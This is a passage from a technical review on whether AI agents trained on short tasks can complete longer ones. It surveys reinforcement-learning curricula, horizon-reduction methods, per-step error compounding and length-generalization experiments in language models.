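Myers and colleagues also measured η at three distances for an ant in a winding maze and for a simulated humanoid, again after training within 10 metres. They compared CMD-1 with contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which here used an L2 architecture:

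| Doubling of distance | Ant maze, CMD-1 | Ant maze, CRL | Humanoid, CMD-1 | Humanoid, CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 metres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 to 30 metres | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 to 50 metres | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The top row lies within the training range, so it shows mastery of familiar distances rather than transfer. CMD-1 does better in every other row, and by a very large margin in the maze. But η drops sharply with distance for both methods, and from 25 to 50 metres it is well below the 0.5 needed for an infinite reach.

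A high retention factor over one doubling of distance is weak evidence about later doublings. In the maze, CMD-1 kept 93% of its success from 15 to 30 metres. Extrapolating from that with a constant η gives a 50% horizon about 750 times the trained distance. But CMD-1's success rate at 50 metres can't have been above 25%, because it kept only a quarter of whatever it had at 25 metres. If success falls steadily with distance, the true 50% horizon was less than five times the trained distance.

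### Longer distances and unfamiliar states

Better methods have since extended the range. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an ant on stretches of only 4 metres and tested it in mazes of increasing size. The largest maze takes up to 4,000 steps to cross, and of the four methods they compared in it, only theirs ever succeeded.

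They also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single actions, such as putting one object on a plate, and then tested it on sequences of up to four actions, which the training data did not include. Their method held up better than the other methods as the sequences got longer, and on the two hardest tasks only it and one other method succeeded at all. In one of those tasks, the robot had to open a drawer before it could put an object inside. Because the second step depended on the first, this is closer to METR's idea of a long task than navigating a maze is, although four short actions are still a very small project.

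The assumption of no unseen states matters a great deal. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues tested it in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), using an agent that carries boxes around a grid. In training, the agent moved boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by making two familiar moves in a row.

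With several boxes, the agent might carry one to the final quarter while the others are still in the intermediate one, and no training episode contained a board like that. Performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew. Even methods designed to join pieces of experience could fail once the agent reached arrangements it had never seen. Eight boxes on a five-by-five grid allow more than a million arrangements, so training can't easily cover them all.

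Bortkiewicz and colleagues also found that larger networks narrowed the performance gap between training and test tasks, and that size mattered more than the choice between the two main families of learning method. This is encouraging for the transfer claim because, if scale alone improves transfer, η could rise as developers build larger models, even if no one designs a network around the triangle inequality. However, the result comes from small grids and doesn't show how far the improvement continues.

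Training on longer tasks can also damage the short-range skill that the theorem depends on. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained policies on goals at various distances, then tested them with a perfect planner that gave them only nearby subgoals. Policies that learned by imitation got much worse at reaching these subgoals if their training had included more distant goals. Reinforcement learning reduced the damage but did not always remove it.

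Their explanation is that a distant goal gives little information about the next action. A robot can put away three objects in six orders that all end in the same state, so a picture of that state doesn't show which object to pick up first. A network trained on many such examples learns to rely less on the goal, even when the goal is close. The long-range policy recovered much of the lost performance when a policy trained only on short trips served as its teacher.

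Doubling the trained length doubles the time horizon only if the agent still succeeds reliably at the new length and η doesn't fall. If training at the longer length weakens the short-range skill, the horizon won't fully double.

### Doubtful assumptions for language agents

Myers and colleagues leave language-based agents to future work, and several of their assumptions fit such agents badly. The most doubtful is that long tasks contain no unseen states. A long trip through a maze uses the same corridors as a short one. Three months into a software project, however, an agent faces a large body of code, much of which it wrote, with old design decisions and half-finished changes. A ten-minute exercise rarely starts from anything similar. Developers could cover more of these states by taking short exercises from the middle of long projects, but they would need to have those projects first.

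The theorem's requirement that an agent succeed on all nearby goals from every starting point is also demanding. An agent that passes nearly every short coding test may still be unable to fix a certain kind of database fault. It would lose one question on a short test, but on a long project the fault can block everything that depends on the database, unless the agent finds a way around it.

The theorem also assumes that the policy observes the whole state. A language agent observes only what is in its context window, so two situations with the same context can require different actions.

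The theory is also hard to apply to tasks whose goal isn't a single state. A maze has one goal state, and every step either brings the agent closer to it or doesn't. An instruction such as "make this program easier to maintain" has many acceptable results and no agreed measure of distance to any of them, so it is unclear what would count as a waypoint on a shortest route. Myers and colleagues suggest extending the theory to tasks specified by language, rewards or preferences.

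A rough test of planning invariance in language agents would be easy to run. Researchers could give one agent a long task as a whole, give an identical agent the same task one milestone at a time, and compare their success rates. If the milestones help a lot, the agent isn't planning-invariant, and its skill on short tasks would not fully carry over to tasks it has to organise on its own. If the milestones make no difference and the agent is good at the separate stages, its remaining failures on long tasks must have another cause, such as accumulated errors.

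Early results from language models are mixed. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on versions of a task with fewer steps do better on longer versions, which they call horizon generalization. But *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports that a small model that had mastered four-action workflows completed only 25% of eight-action ones and no sixteen-action ones, which corresponds to an η of 0.25 and then zero. Success rates can also fall quickly for larger models without such narrow training. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), the success rate of GPT-5 variants on tasks in a simulated physical environment fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks got longer.

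## Training on progressively longer tasks in classical reinforcement learning

Long before language-model agents, reinforcement learning researchers wanted agents that could finish long games and multi-stage robot tasks. Practice on short tasks alone was rarely enough. Some researchers started with short versions of a task and lengthened them as the agent improved, which is called a length curriculum. Others shortened the problem, for example by splitting a long route into stretches the agent could already manage. Most of these agents learned from scratch in games or simulators, so the researchers knew what lengths they had practised. Length here means steps or game time, not human working time.

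### Why long tasks are hard to learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. If a task gives a reward only after N exact actions, and the agent gets each one right half the time by chance, it needs about 1,000 attempts to succeed once when N is 10 and about a million when N is 20. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach the first key. Salimans and Chen note in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

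When a reward does arrive, the agent has to work out which actions earned it, which is called the credit assignment problem. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's agent for the game, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 moves per game. A win gives little information about whether any one move helped, so the developers added rewards for things like kills and wealth. OpenAI (2018) tried removing these extra rewards in a simpler one-against-one version. An agent rewarded only for winning trained about ten times as slowly and ended up well below the company's best agent for that version.

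Errors in value estimates also build up. Many methods learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. In temporal difference learning, the agent adjusts its estimate for one state to match the reward it receives plus its estimate for the next state. Any error in the later estimate therefore passes back to the earlier one. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that the error at the start of a task is exactly the sum of the one-step errors along the way. If those errors are random and nearly independent, the typical error at the start is about

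E = √(H × L)

where H is the number of steps and L the average squared error of one step. To keep E the same on a task twice as long, the agent has to halve L, much as an agent that can't repair its mistakes has to halve its error rate.

### The discount factor as an adjustable horizon

Most reinforcement learning agents give later rewards less weight. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its full value, where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts for half:

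half-life = T × ln 0.5 / ln γ

where T is the time per step. OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds. With γ at 0.998, a reward loses half its weight after 346 steps, or 46 seconds. With γ at 0.9997, that takes 2,310 steps, or about five minutes. An increase of less than 0.2% in γ makes the half-life more than six times as long.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly different measure, T / (1 − γ), called the horizon. The horizon is 67 seconds and 444 seconds for the same two settings.

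With a low γ, a step towards a distant goal barely raises the value of the agent's state. If γ is 0.99 and the goal is worth 1, being 10 steps away is worth 0.009 more than being 11 steps away, but being 500 steps away is worth only 0.00007 more than being 501 steps away. As Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues point out in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such differences can become smaller than the network's estimation error, and the agent then can't tell which state is better. A high γ makes the learning signal noisy, because many unrelated events happen between an action and a reward ten minutes later. One solution is to start with a low γ and raise it once the agent plays reasonably well.

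### Starting near the goal and moving back

A robot that has to insert a key into a lock and turn it will almost never succeed by accident. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a simulated arm with the key starting at or near its final position, then gradually moved the start further away. They found new starts by making random movements from existing ones, and kept those from which the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, because an agent learns little from tasks it always or never completes. A third of the starts in each round came from earlier rounds, so that the arm would not forget how to succeed from them.

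For comparison, they trained the same arm from starts scattered across the whole area. It succeeded about 2% of the time with the key and 10% of the time on a second task, placing a ring on a peg. Nearly all successes came from starts very close to the goal. The arm had learned the last few movements, but this skill did not transfer to more distant starts, even though training included them. With the reverse curriculum, the arm succeeded from a wide range of distant starts.

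This is direct evidence that skill at short range doesn't always extend by itself. But the networks had only two layers of 64 units, and starting far away also requires movements that starting nearby doesn't, such as lining up the key with the lock. Some of the failure may therefore reflect missing skills rather than poor transfer of existing ones.

Salimans and Chen applied the same idea to Montezuma's Revenge. They recorded one 15-minute game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500. The agent began training near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, the program moved the start slightly earlier. The final agent played from the beginning and scored 74,500, against 41,098 for the best earlier method in their comparison. It also found diamonds that they had missed in the recorded game.

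However, the agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Salimans and Chen failed to find settings that worked for the full curriculum in some other games, such as Gravitar and Pitfall.

A reverse curriculum is close to the best case for transfer, because each new task is a short unfamiliar stretch followed by a task the agent has already learned. Practice on shorter tasks made each longer one learnable, but practice on the game's final minutes was not enough for the agent to master the whole game. The agent still had to train on progressively longer tasks, up to the full length.

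Later methods relax some of the requirements. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) first works backwards through a few demonstrations, then trains the agent from a wider range of starting points. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a separate pace for each variant of a task and returns to easier starting points after failures. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), an agent for a card game restarts from states in its own past games, more often from situations where complete games tend to fail. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies the backward schedule to language-model agents.

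Training on longer tasks can also make a policy forget earlier skills. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), which covers simulated humanoid robots that move objects, identifies this forgetting as one of two main obstacles to longer tasks, along with a bias towards easy rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that training on distant goals can damage performance on near ones, but that policies could still perform well if distant goals were rarer in training than near ones.

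### OpenAI Five's lengthening horizon

OpenAI Five played full-length games of Dota 2 against itself, typically about 45 minutes each. Over ten months of training, its developers raised the horizon over which it weighed future rewards from 60 to 840 seconds, rather than lengthening the task. In April 2019 the agent beat the reigning world champions. A standard algorithm with enough computing power was sufficient, although OpenAI had expected such long horizons to require fundamentally new methods.

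The agent learned from pieces of these games about 34 seconds long, with a value estimate standing in for everything that happened afterwards. Within a piece, training passed corrections back through the network's memory over only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). Short pieces of experience can therefore teach an agent to plan minutes ahead. But these pieces came from every stage of full games, so the agent had seen the late-game situations that its early decisions led to, which an agent trained only on games that stopped after 34 seconds would never have seen.

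Berner and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon helped by taking a Dota 2 agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continuing to train copies of it with different horizons. Copies with longer horizons won more often against the original, up to the longest horizons tried (6 to 12 minutes). The gains shrank as the horizon grew, perhaps because few decisions in the game have effects that far ahead.

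A second agent, Rerun, was trained from scratch on the final version of the game, with a horizon that rose only from 180 to 360 seconds. It used about a fifth as much training compute as the final OpenAI Five and won more than 98% of its games against it. Raising the horizon to 840 seconds was therefore not necessary to reach that level. Rerun also avoided the many changes to the game and the network that OpenAI Five went through during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

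### Methods that shorten the problem

An agent may be able to complete every part of a long task and still fail to put the parts together. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, tested this with an agent that navigates simulated houses by sight. In training, 80% of its goals were within four steps. Their program then linked remembered views that the agent judged to be close together, which produced a map, and used a standard shortest-path algorithm to choose waypoints. They tested the agent in 22 houses it had never seen, with and without this planner:

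| Distance to goal | Agent alone | Agent with planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | under 20% | almost 80% |
| 20 steps | near 0% | 40% |

Planning roughly quadrupled success on trips of 10 steps and made trips of 20 steps possible, with no further training of the agent. The skills learned on short trips were nearly enough for longer ones once a planner organised them. However, the planner relied on 1,000 random observations from each new house, and a single false link between two distant places could send the agent on an impossible route. Even with planning, success halved between 10 and 20 steps, a retention factor of about 0.5.

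Other methods shorten the problem during training. A hierarchical agent uses one policy to choose a subgoal some way ahead and another to reach it. A multi-step method adds up the rewards from n recorded steps before it relies on a value estimate. With n = 64, information crosses a 4,096-step task in 64 jumps instead of 4,096, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data could make such methods unnecessary. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Their four simulated tasks included rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They increased the data to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount, but none of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, and all four failed completely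 on the eight cubes. Making the networks up to 35 times larger improved results on some tasks, but the agents still did not master them.

The same methods did solve versions with fewer objects, which suggests that length was the problem. But extra cubes also multiply the possible arrangements, so this comparison can't separate length from variety. A simpler test, the "combination lock", separates them better. An agent has to learn the correct action for each state in a sequence of 256 to 4,096, and a mistake sends it back to the start. Park and colleagues compared one-step and 64-step versions of the same learning method, which had the same answers to learn. As the lock got longer, performance fell faster for the one-step version, and the errors in its value estimates were largest far from the goal.

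On the four robot tasks, multi-step and hierarchical methods often performed much better with more data. Only Park and colleagues' own approach, which combined the two ideas, made real progress on all four tasks, and it didn't master them all. For these methods, more data alone did not overcome long horizons. This is consistent with the OpenAI Five results, because OpenAI Five generated fresh games throughout training and received frequent intermediate rewards, while Park and colleagues' agents learned from fixed recordings and received a signal only at the goal.

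Shortening the problem also has drawbacks. A multi-step method follows recorded actions, and poor ones can introduce bias that grows in proportion to the length of the task. The method that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026 therefore extends an estimate through a recorded action only if it rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. It outperformed earlier horizon-reduction methods on long robot tasks, although most of its estimates still reached only one or a few steps ahead. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more basic objection that cutting a long task into short pieces can permanently discard information. For instance, if an early choice matters only after a piece ends, nothing in that piece shows which choice was right.

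A newer family of methods estimates the value of a long route by joining two shorter routes. *Transitive RL* (2025) found that this works better on long tasks than standard value learning. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) always splits the route at its midpoint, so a 1,024-step route needs 10 rounds of joining and a 2,048-step route needs 11. Doubling the length adds only one round in which errors can build up, although it also doubles the number of segments to learn. So far the approach depends on tasks with a definite goal state, and *Transitive RL* leaves tasks with random outcomes as an open problem.

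### What each doubling costs

The closest thing to a measurement of how much more training each doubling of task length requires comes from a toy problem. Salimans and Chen used a "cliff walk", a row of N positions where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the edge. Training time grew exponentially with N when the agent always started at the beginning, but only with the square of N under a reverse curriculum.

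Quadratic growth is a large improvement, but each doubling still takes more training than the last. If 10 positions take 100 units of training, 20 take 400 and 40 take 1,600. The first doubling adds 300 units and the second adds 1,200, so the doubling difficulty factor, d, is 4.

The toy problem is designed to have no transfer, so nothing the agent learns at one position helps at another. Each doubling therefore requires twice as many new lessons as the last, and each practice attempt takes twice as many steps. If transfer kept the number of attempts per doubling constant, d would still be 2, because the attempts would keep getting longer. For d to fall below 1, the number of attempts would have to drop by more than half at every doubling. An agent could avoid some of these steps by practising only the new stretch and using a value estimate for the rest, but it would then depend on the accuracy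 of that estimate.

None of the three curriculum studies reports how the training required grows with task length for a realistic task. Florensa and colleagues plot success averaged over all starts, both near and far. Berner and colleagues track playing strength against compute, but their games are all roughly the same length. Salimans and Chen give only a total for Montezuma's Revenge, about 50 billion frames. They could have recorded how much training it took to move the start from one minute before the end to two, then four, then eight. But some rooms are much harder than others, so a reliable estimate of d would require the same record from many games.

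## Step-by-step execution tests on language models

Researchers can make a task longer without making any step harder, for example by asking a language model that adds two numbers well to keep a running total of 10 numbers, then 100, then 1,000. The steps stay the same, so a failure on the longer list can't come from missing knowledge or a more complicated plan. Real tasks rarely get longer in this way, but these tests help show how far greater reliability alone could extend the length of tasks that models can complete.

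### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

If a single error ruins the task and the steps are independent, an agent with a step accuracy of p completes n steps with probability p^n. This falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the 50% length ten times as long, from 69 steps in the earlier example to 693, even though accuracy on a test of single steps rises by less than one percentage point.

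Repairing mistakes has the same effect. If the agent still gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error:

| Step accuracy | 50% length, no repair | 50% length, nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 69 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 6,931 steps |

Time horizons could therefore have grown quickly because models became slightly more reliable at each step, without becoming better planners. This explanation competes with the idea that shared planning skill drives the growth, but the two overlap because error repair is itself a general agentic skill. If an agent learned on short tasks to catch nine errors in ten and still did so on long ones, transfer would make its horizon ten times as long. That would be a one-time gain. To increase its horizon tenfold again,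 the agent would have to catch 99 errors in 100.

Whether successive doublings of task length come faster depends on how the error rate falls. If it starts at 1% and drops by 0.1 percentage points a month, it halves after five months, halves again after another two and a half, and reaches zero after ten. If it drops by the same proportion every month, each doubling takes the same time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the second case. Steady exponential growth in task length then requires ever smaller gains in step accuracy, so progress can appear to slow on short tests while continuing at the same rate on long tasks.

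A per-step error rate of about 1% is realistic for current agents. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, tool calls failed on 0.3% to 1.6% of steps across 15 recent models. These failure rates are only a rough guide to the error rate, since a failed call may do no lasting harm and an agent may make the wrong call without triggering a failure.

Repairing nine errors in ten is more optimistic than the rate in *When to Intervene?* (2026), where agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones. That rate would make the 50% length 2.3 times as long as it would be without repairs. Repairs also take extra steps, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

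### Running totals with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a test of execution alone. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The test supplied the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only had to carry out the steps.

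Sinha and colleagues first tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99%, its chance would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge. When looking up and adding were tested separately, models did both almost perfectly over long runs. The difficulty came from having to keep a running total at the same time.

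A second test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one per 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one per 540. Their step accuracies therefore differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, although GPT-5 handled 18 times as many words.

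Developers probably didn't train these models specifically to add up thousands of dictionary entries, so reasoning training on other problems seems to have improved their execution of long tasks. This fits the transfer claim. But outsiders don't know how long those other problems were, so the result doesn't show that training on short ones was enough.

### How errors in the context cause more errors

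The models keeping a running total became less accurate as the task went on. One possible cause was the growing amount of text in the context window. Another possible cause, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, was that seeing its own earlier mistakes made a model more likely to make new ones.

To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen fraction of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when every past answer was correct, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct history, but they still lost accuracy when the history contained many errors.

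Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their context were wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. They also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, and worked out each new turn largely afresh.

Later experiments show that errors in the context still affect reasoning models in some settings. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem with a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate fell from 59% to 21% and GPT-5's from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%. Open models did worse even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also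 found that errors in the context can mislead models that would otherwise be confident of their answers. A complete wrong argument is probably more misleading than a wrong total, which may explain why reasoning helped less here.

In agents, self-conditioning can mean repeating a failed action. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and copying the wording of the call accounts for 83% of the effect. Deleting the failed call doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same context will make the call again.

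An accurate record outside the model can stop an error from spreading. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger task of up to 400 steps in which it had to number every record. When Serval secretly added 10 to one of the model's past counts, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct number within two steps in all 20 runs. The experiment supplied the correct count, whereas an agent that kept its own record would have to keep it accurate.

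Self-conditioning makes each doubling of task length harder than the simple formula suggests. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as a constant plus a part that grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken. If the growing part causes most failures, the expected number of errors rises with the square of task length. To double the length, developers then have to cut the rate of growth to a quarter, rather than a half. The measured error rate rose modestly over the study's 60 steps, and these results don't show whether error rates rise in real work.

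### Tests on newer models

Newer models still make more errors as tasks get longer. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) gave eight models sets of logical rules and facts and asked whether a statement followed from them. A problem's depth is the length of its longest chain of rules. All eight models did well on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5, the best of them, scored 67% at depth 20.

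However, the work grows faster than the depth. The median problem has about 2,500 tokens (pieces of words) at depth 10 and 62,000 at depth 22, and the proof uses every rule and fact, so doubling the depth requires far more than twice as many steps. Al-Negheimish and colleagues also tested four open models on texts of the same length. Accuracy fell from 86% on questions of depth 0 to 68% on questions of depth 10, so longer chains reduced accuracy even without more text.

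*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures they had to follow exactly. Average accuracy fell from 63% for five steps to 20% for 95. If the error rate per step were constant, 63% at five steps would imply almost no successes at 95. Averaging across models probably explains much of the difference, because the strongest models keep succeeding long after the weakest have failed. But even Kimi-K2.5, the largest model tested, lost more than 55 percentage points. The models almost never corrected a wrong first answer, and counting any later answer as well as the first raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points.

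A model can still carry out a long procedure if the software around it saves the information it needs. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that depended on one another. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were exactly right. An accuracy of 99% per step would give 14%. Another 71 runs, some aborted during development, never produced an answer.

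The model usually failed unless its earlier reasoning stayed in its context. Qwen3, however, did well on the running-total test without its earlier reasoning, possibly because a running total needs only the latest number, whereas MD5 requires the model to carry four large numbers and swap their positions every round. The best way to manage context therefore varies between tasks, and changing the scaffold can let an agent complete longer tasks without the model gaining any new skill.

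The simple formula also fails when errors cluster on a few difficult steps. Suppose an agent performs 199 steps perfectly but always gets the 200th wrong. Its average step accuracy is 99.5%, so the formula predicts a 37% chance of success, but the agent never succeeds. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a similar pattern in a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. They gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most moves had almost no errors, but in larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. A majority vote among repeated attempts didn't help on these moves because the model kept making the same mistake.

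Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out the next eight moves whenever its attempts disagreed, so that it could notice when a move led to a contradiction. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles that required 195 moves, whereas working one move at a time failed beyond 143 moves. A short check repaired errors in a much longer task, as the transfer claim requires, but the researchers built it into the procedure instead of training the model to use it.

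The newest models in these tests also score lower on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On 13-stage sequences, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold were about a fifth of those on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

### Training on chains of short problems

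Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested directly whether practice on short chains of problems improves performance on longer ones. They linked school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For instance, a babysitter's earnings in the first problem might set the price of a wallet in the second. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The model received a reward only if its final answer was correct.

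For comparison, they gave another copy of the model the same total amount of training on single problems only. The table gives success rates:

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Curriculum up to 2 | Curriculum up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 35% | 37% | 56% | 59% |
| 3 | 20% | 21% | 29% | 36% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 12% | 19% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
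| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Practice on single problems barely improved the model's success on the longer chains, but practice on chains of two nearly doubled its success on chains of four, which that stage of training did not include. Skills therefore transferred to longer tasks only after the model had practised using one answer to find another.

The gain was still modest. From one problem to two, the curriculum raised the retention factor, η, from 0.42 to 0.68. From two to four, η rose from 0.19 to 0.32, and from four to eight it rose from zero to only 0.12. The 50% length stayed below three problems. Later stages also added less, although each had the same number of training steps. Training on chains of three raised success on chains of five from 6.3% to 8.6%, but the stages with four and five problems added only 0.6 percentage points each. If doublings were getting easier, the later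 stages should have added more, though a larger model might have had more room to improve.

Motwani and colleagues argue that long chains of problems require skills beyond those needed to solve single problems. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of chains of two, but it solved 35%. They attribute the gap to a lack of skills such as keeping track of intermediate values. Some of the gap may instead come from the unfamiliar format, which lists several problems at once and refers to answers the model hasn't yet found.

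The order of training also mattered. A copy trained only on chains of five and one trained on a random mix of lengths both did worse on chains of five than the untrained model. As in classical reinforcement learning, the model rarely received a reward when it started with long tasks.

The curriculum also improved results on harder tests that did not consist of linked problems. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, average accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain is less than two questions per attempt. Success on a set of logic problems rose from 23% to 47%, although results on geometry got slightly worse. The new skill was useful beyond the word problems, but these tests are harder as well as longer, so they don't show how far it extends when only length increases.

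### Arithmetic beyond the training length

Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have often failed on problems longer than those in their training data. Studies before 2025 found this even for copying a string of digits or adding numbers. Researchers call the ability to solve such longer problems length generalization. Some researchers improved it by changing how the network represents positions in the text, or by labelling the digits to show which ones belong together. These changes suited particular tasks and were hard to apply to general language models.

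In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) kept a standard transformer and changed its training. They first trained a small network to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. It could then add 17-digit numbers fairly well, so they had it answer 50,000 such problems and trained it on its own answers. They repeated this with 18 digits, then 19, and so on, until it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. They supplied no correct answers beyond 16 digits.

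On harder tasks, wrong answers got into the training data and made the next round's answers worse, until the process collapsed. Lee and colleagues prevented this by discarding suspiciously short answers and keeping only those on which several separately trained networks agreed. On one multiplication task, requiring at least four of five networks to agree raised the accuracy of the training data from 31% to 93%. With both filters, networks that had learned to multiply five-digit numbers went on to multiply nine-digit ones.

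If each round adds one digit, going from 16 to 32 digits takes 16 rounds and going from 32 to 64 takes 32. The doubling difficulty factor, d, is then 2 when effort is measured in rounds. But Lee and colleagues found that progress could speed up as networks learned from longer examples, and in some cases the length they could handle grew exponentially with the number of rounds. Each doubling then takes the same number of rounds, so d is about 1. It would be higher if effort were measured in computing power, because longer problems take more compute to generate and train on. Even this very favourable case therefore doesn't clearly show that each doubling takes less effort than the last.

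### What the tests leave out

A running total has one correct value after every step, but real work often starts with an unclear request, and the agent has to decide what the person wants before it can plan. If someone asks for a faster website, the agent may have to choose between shrinking the images and rewriting the database. The environment can also change during the work, such as when a colleague edits the same file, so an agent can execute its original plan perfectly and still fail. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

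The tests are also harsher than real work in some ways. An agent with ordinary tools would add 2,000 numbers by writing a short program, which would make no arithmetic mistakes. Software tools also return error messages and test results, while most of these experiments gave the model no sign that it had gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, notes that without such feedback, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves.

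Better execution would help more with some kinds of work than with others. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) traced 19% of failures in a set of computer-use tasks to execution, and 57% to planning or misjudging the state of the task. In long data analyses, *LongDS-Bench* (2026) attributed 52% to 69% of each model's failures to forgetting earlier results, using the wrong version of them or building on past mistakes. These errors are much closer to what keeping a running total tests.

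## Agents trained on short workflows and tested on longer ones

In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained tool-using agents only on short jobs and then tested them on longer ones. Some mostly failed on jobs twice as long as those in training, while others still worked at eight times the length. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the agent can see when it chooses its next action.

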